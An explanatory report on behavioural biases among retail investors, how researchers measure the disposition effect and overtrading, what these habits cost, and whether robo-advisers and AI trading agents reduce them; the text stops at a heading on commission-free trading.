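# Behavioural biases in retail investing and whether automated advisers remove them

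## Which biases are at issue, and what would it mean to remove them?

Retail investors are individuals who buy and sell securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, with their own money. Since the late 1990s, economists have studied their brokerage records and repeatedly found the same few habits. Many retail investors sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen, trade more often than is profitable, buy what has recently gone up, and hold only a few securities, mostly from their own country. Behavioural finance, the branch of economics that studies how psychology affects financial decisions, treats these habits as biases, meaning systematic departures from what would serve the investor's own aims.

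Software that recommends or runs a portfolio by rule came on the market in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and more recently people have begun asking chatbots about money. There is reason to hope that automation helps, because a program that does not use the price the investor paid for a share will not hold on to it just to avoid selling at a loss. It is harder to establish whether the investor ends up better off.

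### Five habits in one account

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained since purchase more readily than those that have lost. Ruth, a hypothetical investor, bought shares in a retailer and a carmaker at $40 each. When the retailer had risen to $52 and the carmaker had fallen to $25, she sold the retailer and kept the carmaker, planning to sell it once it was back at $40. A gain or loss is on paper while she holds the shares and is realised when she sells them. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the proportion of available gains that an investor realises with the proportion of available losses. The price Ruth paid has no bearing on what either company will earn next. In a taxable US account, her choice also has a tax disadvantage, because she owes tax on the retailer's gain, while selling the carmaker would have given her a loss to set against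 it.

Ruth used the money from selling her shares in the retailer to buy shares in a chipmaker, because their price had doubled in a year. Economists call this trend chasing, or buying securities because they have recently risen. It seems to conflict with the disposition effect, since Ruth sold one stock because it had gone up and bought another for the same reason. The difference is that she already owned the first and could compare its price with what she had paid.

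Overtrading means trading so much that the costs exceed what the trades bring in. Turnover is the share of a portfolio's value that an investor buys or sells in a period. If an investor with a $50,000 portfolio sells shares worth $50,000 over a year and buys others worth as much, her turnover is 100%.

She now owns shares in four companies, all American, two of them with headquarters in Ohio. This is home bias, which means holding more domestic or local securities than a diversified portfolio would. It is also under-diversification, which means holding so few securities, or such similar ones, that trouble at one company affects the whole account. The risk specific to a single security is called idiosyncratic risk, and investors earn no extra return for bearing it because anyone can avoid it by holding many securities.

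### What the habits cost

Suppose that over many years Ruth's account returns an average of 7% a year before costs. Commissions and the gap between the prices at which she can buy and sell a share at any given moment take 1% of the account each year, leaving her a return of 6%. To judge either figure, she needs a benchmark, the return on a portfolio she could have held instead, usually a broad market index. If the benchmark is 8%, Ruth trails it by one percentage point before costs and by two after. Investors measure such gaps in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so she is 200 basis points behind after costs. Half of that gap comes from what she bought and sold, and half from trading costs.

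An index fund would have earned Ruth close to the 8%. Such a fund holds the securities in an index to match its return, and it can charge low fees because it trades little. With a fee of 10 basis points, she would have earned 7.9%.

Her account also swings more than the fund would. Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, measures how far returns typically stray from their average; take 30% a year for Ruth's four companies and 16% for the fund. The Sharpe ratio combines return and volatility in one number. MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the formula:

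S = (r − r_f) / σ

Here r is the return on the portfolio, r_f is the return on a risk-free asset such as a short-term government bill, and σ is the volatility. With a risk-free rate of 3%, the fund's ratio is (7.9 − 3) / 16, or 0.31, and Ruth's is (6 − 3) / 30, or 0.10. She earns about a third as much excess return for each unit of risk. Comparing returns alone would miss this, so studies of diversification often report a return loss, the expected return an investor forgoes by holding a poorly diversified portfolio instead of an efficient one of equal risk.

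### Who decides: four kinds of automation

Products that people lump together under "algorithms" or "AI" differ most in who makes the decision to trade.

- Trading algorithm: a program that buys and sells by a rule. Whoever wrote or chose the rule made the decision in advance.
- Recommendation tool: software that proposes a portfolio or a trade and leaves the investor to accept or ignore it.
- Automated manager: software that trades the client's account itself once the client has agreed to a plan.
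- Chatbot adviser: a large language model, meaning a program trained on vast amounts of text that can hold a conversation, which answers an investor's questions. The investor decides what to ask and what to do with the answer.

The term "robo-adviser" covers both recommendation tools, which leave the investor to make any changes, and automated managers, which make the changes without waiting for the investor. Bianchi and Brière (2021), in *Robo-Advising for Small Investors*, studied a recommendation tool that a French asset manager introduced in August 2017 for workplace savings plans, in which employees divide part of their pay among a menu of funds. The tool profiles the employee and proposes an allocation. It later sends an email alert if the portfolio has drifted too far from the target, but the employee has to log in and make the correction. An employee who ignores the email keeps the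 drifted portfolio.

Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report*, which assessed 16 American providers, describes how a typical automated manager works. The client fills in a questionnaire about investing experience, feelings about risk and loss, and the likelihood of selling when markets fall. The questions vary by provider, and their number ranges from a handful to more than a dozen. The software turns the answers into a risk level and assigns a matching portfolio, usually of low-cost index funds. A bold client might get 90% shares and 10% bonds, and a cautious one 40% shares and 60% bonds. When a major holding drifts from its target by a set amount, often five percentage points, the software rebalances the portfolio by selling part of what has grown and buying what has shrunk.

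The median fee among these providers was 0.25% of assets a year, against about 1% for a human adviser. On $50,000 that is $125 instead of $500. Fees on the underlying funds are usually extra, and flat charges can take a large share of small accounts. Morningstar calculated that one provider's cheapest plan, at $3 a month, took 2.53% a year from its estimated average account of $1,425. Some costs do not appear as fees. Portfolios at Schwab, a large provider, held 13% in cash on average, which reduces losses when markets fall but tends to lower returns over long periods.

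Morningstar put the American digital advice market at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, about 2% of a retail market of $36.8 trillion. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) gives close to $2 trillion for 2025, a figure from the data company Statista. Statista's *AUM of robo-advisors worldwide 2019-2028* estimates assets under management for the whole world, so geography probably explains much of the gap.

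Many investors have quickly taken up chatbots as a source of information, but far fewer let them make decisions. Almazora (2026) reports in *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* that the fund company Vanguard surveyed 6,686 of its own investors in June 2026. About one in three had used AI for help with personal finance, investing or retirement planning. Even among the younger ones, only 4% used it to make decisions on their behalf. Vanguard is known for index funds, and people who trade actively elsewhere may well be more willing to let AI decide for them.

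In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began to let customers connect AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as answer questions, to a separate account where the agent places trades. More than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by the end of September, according to Almazora. By default the customer must approve each trade, so the agent is in effect a recommendation tool. If the customer turns that setting off, the agent becomes an automated manager, but without the standard fund portfolios and drift limits that such managers ordinarily have. If the customer tells it to buy shares that have fallen sharply and sell them when they recover, which is one of Robinhood's own examples, it becomes a trading algorithm.

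### Three meanings of "removing" a bias

A claim that automation removes a bias can mean that the account contains fewer biased trades, that the investor now decides differently even without the software, or that the investor earns a higher return after costs. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Suppose Ruth moves $40,000 of her $50,000 into a trading program that picks shares by a formula and ignores what she paid for them. It sells gains and losses at the same rate, so the disposition effect in that account falls to zero. But the program replaces as many holdings in a year as Ruth did, at the same cost, and its picks do no better than hers. Its 0.25% fee therefore lowers her return after costs on that money from 6% to 5.75%, or by $100 a year. In the $10,000 she kept, she still sells the chipmaker after a small rise and waits for the carmaker to reach $40. The program has reduced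 the number of biased trades, but Ruth's habits are unchanged and she has less money.

Ruth's return can also rise while her habits stay the same. If her broker halved her trading costs, she would gain 50 basis points a year and keep selling her winners.

An automated manager would probably do more for Ruth. If she put the whole $50,000 into an all-share portfolio of index funds that matched the benchmark, and paid 10 basis points for the funds and 25 for the service, she would earn 7.65% with about half her previous volatility. That would be a real gain, but it would show nothing about Ruth herself, who would still choose her risk level, her deposits and when to withdraw.

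If an investor's measured disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners more readily than losers, changes after they sign up with an automated manager, the change may reflect only the software's rules. Rebalancing sells part of whatever has risen, which can look like a disposition effect in a count of realised gains and losses. Many automated managers also practise tax-loss harvesting, in which they sell a holding that has lost value, use the loss to reduce the client's tax on gains, and buy a similar fund in its place. This lowers the measured effect. Neither practice involves any feeling about winners and losers.

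### Why users and non-users are a poor comparison

The simplest test would compare the returns of people who use an automated adviser with the returns of people who do not. But people choose to sign up, and those who do may already differ in patience, knowledge or how worried they are about their savings. Bianchi and Brière found that, apart from gender, the characteristics they could observe did little to explain who took up the French tool. This makes the problem worse, because researchers cannot adjust for differences that do not appear in the data. They also found that, among employees who had completed the questionnaire, those whose current portfolio was furthest from the recommended one were the most likely to subscribe.

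Difference-in-differences deals with part of this by comparing the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in a similar untreated group. Suppose an adviser's clients earned 7% a year before joining and 9% afterwards, while similar investors who never joined earned 6% and then 7%. Comparing the two groups afterwards credits the adviser with two percentage points, but the clients were already one point ahead before they joined. Comparing the clients with their own past also gives two points, but the investors who never joined gained one point over the same period. The difference-in-differences estimate is (9 − 7) − (7 − 6), or one percentage point.

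That estimate is right only if the clients' returns would have changed by as much as the other group's had they never joined. A lasting difference between the groups, such as greater patience, does not distort the estimate because it is there both before and after clients join, but a change that happens as they sign up does. For example, a person who inherits money and decides to take charge of her finances may subscribe to an adviser and sell her worst holdings in the same month, and the estimate then attributes the effects of both to the adviser.

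For this reason Bianchi and Brière used several comparison groups: employees whose employers had not offered the tool, employees who had the offer and did nothing, and the "robo-curious", who began the profiling process but did not subscribe. The robo-curious are the most informative group, since they too had become interested in advice at about that time. But something still made them stop where others went on, so Bianchi and Brière also compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they subscribed. The employer and the asset manager decide whether to offer the tool, so an individual's sudden resolve to invest better cannot affect who gets the offer. The resulting estimate is diluted, because the group with the offer includes many people who never used the tool.

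Random assignment removes people's choice of whether to use automated advice. Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in Britain through an online platform and assigned them to one of three conditions in a ten-week investment experiment: advice from an algorithm, an algorithm that carried out its own recommendations unless the participant overruled it, or no help. Almost 80% of those invited in each condition continued to the ten-week stage, so the offer of help did not noticeably change how many took part. But participants were dividing a £50 stake among hypothetical assets, and the algorithm was built to find the best portfolio for each person's taste for risk. Commercial providers mostly keep their methods private, and some take little account of risk preferences. The experiment can therefore isolate the effect of good automated advice, while estimating the effect of the products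 people actually buy requires field data, where people choose for themselves.

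## How is the disposition effect measured, and how large a return gap does it leave?

Almost all researchers who test whether software reduces the disposition effect measure it with a count that Terrance Odean, an economist at the University of California, Davis, published in 1998 in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* People also cite that article for what the habit costs, a gap of 3.4 percentage points over a year. The count describes what investors sell better than it explains why they sell it, and 3.4 points is several times what the habit is likely to cost an ordinary account each year.

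### From a hypothesis to a count

In *The Disposition to Sell Winners Too Early and Ride Losers Too Long*, Shefrin and Statman (1985) named the effect and combined four factors to explain it. Mental accounting means that investors treat each stock as a separate account with its own purchase price, instead of looking at the whole portfolio. Regret aversion makes them put off closing an account at a loss, because doing so would confirm a mistake. Weak self-control explains why an investor who knows she should sell a loser still waits for a deadline, such as the end of the tax year. The fourth factor, taxes, works against the effect by giving investors a reason to sell losers and hold winners.

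The data available at the time could not settle the matter. For example, investors withdrew more money from mutual funds in months when the market did well than in months when it did badly. They may have liked cashing in gains, but they may also have believed that a rising market was about to fall.

Counting sales alone would not have helped. After several good years most of an investor's holdings stand above their purchase price, so most of what she sells will be winners even if she picks at random. Odean divided the number of gains that investors realised by the number they could have realised, and did the same for losses:

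PGR = realised gains / (realised gains + paper gains)

PLR = realised losses / (realised losses + paper losses)

The disposition effect is the proportion of gains realised (PGR) minus the proportion of losses realised (PLR). It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero for someone who sells winners and losers at the same rate.

For example, an investor might hold 20 stocks, 10 above their purchase price and 10 below, and sell three winners and one loser. Her proportion of gains realised (PGR) is 3/10, or 0.3, her proportion of losses realised (PLR) is 1/10, or 0.1, and the difference is 0.2. If 16 of the 20 stocks had been at a gain, the same four sales would give a PGR of 3/16, or 0.19, and a PLR of 1/4, or 0.25. The difference would be −0.06, a slight reverse disposition effect.

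The measure also depends on how many stocks an investor holds. An investor with 50 winners and 50 losers who sells three winners and one loser has a PGR of 0.06 and a PLR of 0.02. The difference is only 0.04, although she is three times as likely to sell a winner as a loser. Someone who owns one winner and one loser and sells the winner scores 1, the maximum. Individual scores from small accounts are therefore very noisy, and Odean pooled the sales of all his investors.

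Ignatius (1999), in a summary of the article for the CFA Institute, describes how Odean classified the stocks that an investor kept. On each day that an account sold something, Odean rebuilt its portfolio from past purchases and compared each remaining stock's price that day with its average purchase price. He counted a paper gain if the stock traded above its average purchase price all day, a paper loss if it traded below that price all day, and neither if that price fell between the day's low and high. Ruth, who paid $40 for her shares in the carmaker, has a paper loss on a day when they trade between $24.60 and $25.40, but the shares are not counted on a day when they trade between $39.50 and $40.30. Because Odean counted only on selling days, an investor who never sells is not in the data, and a losing stock that an investor keeps through ten days of selling is counted ten times.

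### What 10,000 accounts showed

Odean's data came from 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker between January 1987 and December 1993. Barber and Odean (1999), in *The Courage of Misguided Convictions*, put the number of trades in these accounts at 162,948. On the days that counted, Odean found 13,883 realised gains and 79,658 paper gains, and 11,930 realised losses and 110,348 paper losses:

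PGR = 13,883 / 93,541 = 0.148

PLR = 11,930 / 122,278 = 0.098

The difference is 0.05, and investors were about one and a half times as likely to sell a winner as a loser. They also held more losers than winners on these days, although the American market rose strongly over the period. Selling winners and keeping losers raises the share of losers in a portfolio over time.

In December the pattern reversed, with a PGR of 0.108 and a PLR of 0.128. The obvious reason is tax, since December is the last chance to realise a loss that counts for the year. In theory, investors who only wanted to minimise tax would increase their loss selling gradually from January. The ratio of PGR to PLR did fall, from 2.1 in January to 0.85 in December, but the tax motive outweighed the preference for selling winners only in the last month. This also fits Shefrin and Statman's argument about self-control and deadlines.

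Odean checked several sensible reasons investors might have for selling winners. Rebalancing is one, but the effect remained when he counted only sales of a whole holding. Shares that have fallen a long way cost more to trade in proportion to their price, but Ignatius reports that this did not explain the reluctance to sell them. The effect also remained whether or not Odean included commissions and dividends.

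Later work found the same pattern well beyond one broker. Huang and Guenther (2024), in *Information and context matter*, review studies that confirm it among 50,000 American investors in the 1990s and 354,817 traders on the social trading platform eToro, as well as in Finland, Taiwan, Korea, Estonia, China and Israel. Mazzucchelli, Zanotti and colleagues (2026) adapted the count to exchange-traded funds that track Italy's main share index, using almost 9 million transactions. Because some of these funds rise when the index falls and some multiply its movements, the count has to reflect which way and how strongly the investor is betting on the market.

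### From a return spread to a yearly cost

An investor who sells winners and keeps losers is worse off only if the winners go on to do better. Odean therefore followed both groups for 252 trading days, about a year, after each sale. On average, the winners that investors sold beat the broad American market by 2.35 percentage points, while the losers they kept trailed it by 1.06. This left a gap of 3.4 points, so investors who kept their losers because they expected a rebound were, on average, wrong. After two years the gap was 3.6 points, so almost all of it had opened in the first year.

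The 3.4 points apply only to the part of the portfolio that is sold. Suppose an investor with $50,000 sells $10,000 of winners each year when she could have sold $10,000 of losers. She forgoes 3.4% of $10,000, or $340, which is about 0.7% of her account. This is before tax, and the trading costs are the same whichever stock she sells.

Even 0.7 points is high for many investors, because it assumes that every sale was the wrong one. The investor with 20 stocks who sold three winners and one loser also sold a fifth of her portfolio, if the holdings were of equal size. Selling both kinds at the same rate would have meant selling two of each, so only one of her four sales was out of line. That sale was 5% of her portfolio and lowered her return by 0.05 × 3.4, or 0.17 points a year. If an automated adviser charged the usual 0.25% and did nothing for her except eliminate her disposition effect,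 she would end up slightly worse off.

Tax adds to the cost. Suppose Ruth needs $10,000 and pays 15% on gains. If she sells shares in the retailer at $52, she realises a gain of $2,308 and owes $346. If she sells shares in the carmaker at $25, she realises a loss of $6,000, which saves her $900 as long as she has other gains to set it against. The choice changes that year's tax bill by $1,246, far more than the $340 she would expect to lose through the return spread. But most of this difference is a matter of timing, because if she keeps the retailer, she will owe the tax when she eventually sells it. By paying early, she permanently loses only the return on $1,246 in the meantime, or about $87 for each year of delay if her investments earn 7%.

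The 3.4-point gap also comes from one group of investors in one period. During those years, American shares that had done well over the previous months tended to keep doing well for about another year. Where prices tend to reverse instead, selling winners and keeping losers raises returns.

### Why investors sell this way

Most explanations of the disposition effect start from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which for an investor is usually the purchase price. Each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. A simple version gives a gain of x dollars a value of √x and a loss of x dollars a value of −2√x.

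Suppose that over the next year each of Ruth's shares is equally likely to return to $40 or to double its distance from $40. Selling the retailer now gives her a sure gain of $12, worth √12, or 3.5. Keeping it gives her an even chance of gaining $24 or nothing, worth half of √24, or 2.4, so she sells. Selling the carmaker gives her a sure loss of $15, worth −7.7. Keeping it gives her an even chance of losing $30 or nothing, worth −5.5, so she keeps it. Both bets break even on average, but she takes only the one on the carmaker.

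A person with these preferences would probably not have bought the shares, because an even chance of gaining or losing $15 has a value of −1.9 to her. If she bought anyway, she must have thought the odds were well in her favour, and good odds are also a reason to hold on to a winner. Theoretical work by Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong raised doubts of this kind about whether prospect theory implies a disposition effect. They and others have turned to a simpler idea, that people enjoy realising a gain and dislike realising a loss. On this account, an investor who paid $40 for a share should be much more willing to sell at $40.50 than at $39.50, although the two prices are almost the same.

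Investors may also believe that losers will recover and winners will slip back, a belief that need not depend on the price they paid. An experiment by Martin Weber and Colin Camerer, which Huang and Guenther describe, helps to separate this belief from reluctance to sell. In it, 103 German students traded six assets over 14 periods. In one condition, the experimenters sold every holding at the end of each period, and students had to buy back any asset they wanted to keep. Students who expected a loser to recover would have bought it back, while those who had only been avoiding the sale would have had no reason to. The disposition effect fell significantly, which suggests that much of it had come from reluctance to sell.

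If regret causes the disposition effect, it should matter who chose the investment, and several studies in the same review suggest that it does. Investors show less of the effect with mutual funds, where they can blame the fund manager for a poor result, than with shares they picked themselves. People who imagine that they are deciding for someone else also show less of it. In an experimental market with 58 participants at Caltech, the effect weakened when the experimenters made the purchase price less prominent. That would be hard to explain if only beliefs about future prices mattered.

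*Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 237 finance professionals that separated their attitudes to risk and uncertainty from their estimates of what was likely. Only 34% showed the disposition effect, and the main cause appeared to be that they revised their estimates too little when new information arrived.

Suppose that a stock is equally likely to be a good one, which rises in 70% of periods, or a bad one, which rises in 30%. After two rises, the chance that it is good has gone up from 50% to 84%, and the chance of another rise is 64%. An investor who still puts both chances at 50% will sell the stock too readily, and after two falls she will keep it too readily, even if she has no feelings about gains or losses.

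### A V-shaped curve with no step at zero

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but they cannot show which cause dominates in real accounts. To find out, Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, examined trading records from 77,037 accounts at a large American discount broker between 1990 and 1996. Odean had considered only whether a stock stood at a gain or a loss, but they also considered how large the gain or loss was.

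If investors care about the difference between a gain and a loss in itself, they should be noticeably more likely to sell a stock that is slightly up than one that is slightly down. Taxes, company news and beliefs about the company's future should make almost no difference between two such stocks, so a sudden jump in the chance of a sale as the return crosses zero would be good evidence of this preference. Ben-David and Hirshleifer found hardly any jump. For stocks held for up to a year, it could account for at most 3.8% of the disposition effect.

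They instead found a V-shaped pattern, in which investors were least likely to sell a stock that had barely moved and more likely to sell the further it had moved in either direction. One day after purchase, the chance of a sale was 1.57% if the price had moved by 5% or less and 3.03% if it had moved by more. The chance of a sale rose faster with gains than with losses, and for stocks held for more than ten days it did not change with the size of the loss.

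The difference in slope is enough to produce a disposition effect. Suppose the daily chance of selling a stock is 1% at its purchase price, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of gain and by 0.1 points for every 1% of loss. An investor whose holdings range evenly from a 10% loss to a 10% gain will sell winners at an average rate of 2% a day and losers at 1.5%. PGR is therefore higher than PLR, even though the chance of selling does not jump at zero.

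Ben-David and Hirshleifer think speculation can explain the V. An investor who buys a stock because she thinks she knows something has little reason to reconsider while the price stays put. A large move makes her ask whether the price now reflects what she thought she knew or she was wrong. The V was steeper among men and frequent traders, two groups that earlier research had linked to overconfidence. After large moves, investors also bought more of the stocks they already held, and they were more likely to add to losers than to winners. Buying does not realise a gain or a loss, so a preference about realising them cannot explain these purchases.

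There was no significant step even for holdings of up to 20 days, when investors should best remember what they paid. Imprecise memory of the purchase price is therefore unlikely to explain the missing step. The evidence is weaker against the idea that the pleasure of selling at a gain grows smoothly with the size of the gain. Soon after purchase, investors are more likely to sell large losers than small ones, which counts against this idea, but Ben-David and Hirshleifer accept that other motives could be hiding the effect.

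Whether a remedy for the disposition effect works depends on its cause. Software that hides or ignores the purchase price should help an investor who cannot bear to take a loss, but it would do much less for one who sells because she has changed her mind about the company.

### Limit orders can create the pattern

Some of the measured effect may come from investors' use of limit orders. A limit order to sell goes through only if the price reaches a minimum that the investor has set. Suppose an investor buys two stocks at $40 and places a limit order to sell each at $42. One rises to $43, so she sells it at a gain. The other falls to $37, so she still holds it at a loss. Her PGR is 1 and her PLR is 0, although she treated the two stocks the same way.

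Linnainmaa (2010), in *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?*, used simulations and the trading records of all individual investors in Finland. He concluded that limit orders explain a large part of the disposition effect and of the poor returns that individuals earn after they trade. Returns suffer because a limit order to sell tends to execute just when good news has pushed the price up, and the price may then keep rising. Some of Odean's 3.4-point return gap could have arisen in the same way. A trading program that sells through limit orders can also show a disposition effect, even though it has no feelings.

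This matters because retail investors submit many more limit orders than market orders, as De Winne, Luong and Palan noted in a 2022 draft of their study of order types. In the published version, *Retail Investors’ Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026) tested how much limit orders distort the measured effect. Dolan (2026) describes the laboratory experiment in *What 18 years of brokerage data reveals about selling losing stocks*. The 213 participants traded five simulated stocks over 30 "days" of 30 seconds each, in two rounds. In one round they could use only market orders, which gives a score free of the mechanical effect, and in the other they could use both kinds. Limit orders biased the scores slightly, but people who ranked high in one round generally ranked high in the other.

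This supports using the count to tell more biased investors from less biased ones. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect in any one set of accounts, because a measurement bias that raises everyone's score does not change their ranking. The simulated trading days also lasted only 30 seconds, which left little time for a price to rise to the level of a limit order, so the distortion may well be larger in real accounts, where orders can wait for weeks.

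The study then used data from a Belgian online broker, covering more than 26,000 investors and over 5.5 million orders between 2003 and 2021. De Winne and colleagues scored each investor in one three-year window and looked at the same person's orders in the next. Those with high scores placed relatively more sell orders on stocks at a gain. When they did try to sell a loser, they more often set the limit at or above what they had paid, and they set it further above the market price. They also more often used orders that stay open until the investor cancels them. For Ruth, that would mean an order to sell the carmaker at $40 while it trades at $25, which would go through only if the price rose by 60%.

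So limit orders seem to inflate the measured effect, and investors who dislike losses also seem to use limit orders to avoid them. Bian, Chan and colleagues found something similar in order records from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Investors there priced their sell orders less aggressively, or with less urgency to trade, when a stock was at a loss, and even less aggressively when the loss was larger. Linnainmaa, by contrast, had concluded that biases did not appear to drive the choice of orders in Finland.

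The Belgian data also provide some evidence that the disposition effect is a lasting personal trait, since an investor's score in one three-year window predicted how they placed orders in the next. The trait may not be fixed, though, because the studies that Huang and Guenther review find that trading experience strongly predicts the size of a person's disposition effect. Findings on age and gender conflict.

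### Can people learn to stop?

Some attempts to reduce the disposition effect automate selling. In an experiment, Urs Fischbacher and colleagues let participants use orders that would sell a stock once it fell or rose to a price set in advance. Binding orders reduced the effect, but merely reminding participants of their plans did not change it significantly.

Other attempts try to change the person, and Huang and Guenther tested how long such a change lasts. They recruited 132 people in Britain for an online experiment in June 2023. Each participant chose 10 of 14 disguised real stocks, saw how the 10 did over the following year, and decided for each whether to sell or hold. After the second decision, half of the participants read a short text saying that they might be prone to the disposition effect, that it hurts returns, and that it is generally better to hold winners longer and sell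 losers earlier. The text looked like personal feedback, but everyone in the group got the same one. The other half read about the history of stock markets. The researchers calculated PGR minus PLR from the remaining eight decisions. They then invited everyone back after two weeks and after three months to decide about new stocks, without showing the text again.

| | At once | After two weeks | After three months |
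|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 132 | 118 | 108 |
| Disposition effect without the text | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Disposition effect with the text | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Change due to the text | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Change in investment return, in percentage points | −0.1 (not significant) | −4.6 | −2.3 (not significant) |

The text changed behaviour immediately and still did so two weeks later. After three months, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. By then the group that had not read the text no longer showed a significant disposition effect either, which left less to reduce. In the two later rounds, the researchers assigned the stocks instead of letting participants choose them, and people may feel less need to defend a stock they did not choose. About two thirds of the participants had never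 managed their own investments. Among those who had, the change was still significant after three months, but this group was small.

Reading the text did not raise returns. It left them unchanged in the first round, lowered them by 4.6 points in the second and had no significant effect in the third. One reason may be that participants who read it sold more losers but just as many winners, so they held fewer stocks overall. In the first round, the average stock went on to return 52% over two years, including dividends, and anyone who sold early missed some of that. Participants who had not read the text earned 39%.

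The outcome also depended heavily on a few companies. Two of the stocks that had fallen in the first round were Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which then gained 103%, and Under Armour, which lost another 42.5%. Across all participants, those with a stronger disposition effect had lower returns in the first round and higher returns in the other two. Huang and Guenther urge caution about these results because there were so few stocks.

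Guenther and Grace Lordan had earlier tested a similar text on 193 professional traders, most of them in Britain, and it reduced the disposition effect among them too. The researchers concluded that the advice helps with securities whose trends continue but can do harm with those whose prices tend to revert.

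## How much do investors lose by trading too often and at the wrong times?

The disposition effect influences which holdings an investor sells, but how often she trades also matters because every trade costs money, even when she picks the right share. For active investors paying 1990s commissions, trading costs were several times the 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points a year that the disposition effect probably costs.

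### What frequent trading cost

The best-known measurement is in Barber and Odean's *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), which followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the most frequent traders.

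People choose how much to trade, so part of this difference could reflect who the frequent traders were. But everyone who trades pays trading costs, and a rough calculation suggests that these costs alone were large enough to explain the difference.

A year earlier, Odean, in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?*, had estimated trading costs at the same broker, using the 10,000 accounts in which he had counted realised gains and losses. Weighted by trade value, commissions averaged 0.9% on purchases and 0.8% on sales, and the difference between buying and selling prices added about 1%. A round trip (selling one share and buying another with the money) therefore cost about 2.7%.

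The average household in the later study had a turnover of 75% a year and paid 2.7% per round trip, so its costs came to about 2.0 percentage points a year. It trailed the market by only 1.5 points, which implies that its shares slightly beat the market before costs. This is weak evidence of skill, because these households favoured small companies and high-beta shares, which tend to move by more than the market does. Small companies outperformed large ones from 1989 to 1994, and high-beta shares usually gain more when the market rises strongly, as it did in these years.

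The households that traded most trailed the market by 6.5 percentage points a year. An investor who replaced her whole portfolio 2.4 times a year would have lost that much to trading costs, even if the shares she bought did as well as the ones she sold.

Small trades cost much more in proportion to their size. When Odean counted every trade equally, commissions averaged 2.23% on a purchase and 2.76% on a sale, and a round trip cost 5.9%. An investor who swapped one small holding for another needed the new share to beat the old one by nearly six percentage points to break even.

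### The shares investors bought did worse than those they sold

Odean attributes such costly trading to overconfidence. An investor who overrates her knowledge will expect a trade to earn more than it costs when it will not. People who think they are good at picking shares are also more likely to open a trading account, and those who have been lucky tend to credit their own skill and keep trading. In other accounts at the same broker, Odean and Barber found that men traded more than women and that trading reduced men's returns by more.

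Overconfidence of this kind costs an investor, on average, at most her trading costs. Even if she knows nothing useful, the shares she buys do as well on average as those she sells. To do worse than that, she must have some useful information and misread it.

Odean tested this by following the 49,948 purchases and 47,535 sales for which he had daily prices. The returns below start the day after each trade and leave out all costs.

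| Average return after | 84 trading days | 252 trading days | 504 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 1.8% | 5.7% | 24.0% |
| Shares sold | 3.2% | 9.0% | 27.3% |
| Difference, in percentage points | −1.4 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The shares that investors bought did worse than the ones they sold, so the trades left them worse off even before commission. To check that this was not chance, Odean replaced each share with a randomly chosen one of similar size and valuation, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random shares almost never produced as large a gap in returns over one year.

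Investors also sell for reasons other than trying to beat the market, such as needing cash. Odean therefore looked separately at trades in which an investor sold a whole holding at a profit and, within three weeks, bought shares in a company no larger than the one sold. Hardly anyone sells shares to raise cash for three weeks, since borrowing on a credit card would be cheaper. Selling at a profit does not save tax, selling a whole holding is probably not rebalancing, and moving into a company of the same size or smaller is unlikely to be an attempt to reduce risk. Among these trades, the ones most likely to be attempts to earn more, the gap after a year widened to 5.8 points.

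The information investors misread may be past prices. The typical investor in these records bought shares that had risen somewhat more over the previous two years than the shares they sold, but the shares they sold had risen faster in the last few months. The shares bought by the 90% of investors who traded least then fell behind the market over about eight months, nearly as fast as they had pulled ahead of it in the eight months before.

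The 3.3-point gap is similar in size to the 3.4-point gap between the winners that investors sold and the losers they kept. Both gaps come from the same accounts and include the winners that investors sold, so adding them would overstate how much investors lost.

The 3.3 points can't apply to every dollar traded, either. If they did, the average household, with its turnover of 75%, would have lost up to 2.5 points a year on top of its trading costs, but it trailed the market by only 1.5 points in total. Odean gave a $500 purchase the same weight as a $50,000 one, and larger trades may have done better. The households' tilt towards small companies may also have hidden some of the harm. Investors did pick poorly, but trading costs probably account for more of the gap between frequent traders and the market.

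Odean also tested whether these investors moved in and out of the market as a whole at the wrong times. He found no relation between the proportion of purchases in each month's trading and the market's return in the following month, so their mistakes were in which shares they chose.

### Who gained in Taiwan

*Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Unlike records from a single broker, these data show who was on each side of a trade.

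In Taiwan, individuals as a group lost 3.8 percentage points a year by trading, equivalent to 2.2% of gross domestic product or 2.8% of all personal income. The figure includes people who rarely trade, so active traders presumably lost more. Institutions gained 1.5 points a year. *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*, a summary from Barber's university, UC Davis, reports that half of their profits went to foreign institutions. The gain and the loss need not match, because the two groups own different amounts of shares and neither receives the commissions and taxes on trades.

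Nearly all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, which accept an existing price in order to trade immediately. An investor who places one accepts a worse price for speed and may be trading with someone who knows more about the company. In Linnainmaa's Finnish records, however, much of the losses came from patient limit orders, so impatience probably does not explain the losses everywhere.

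### Trading without commissions

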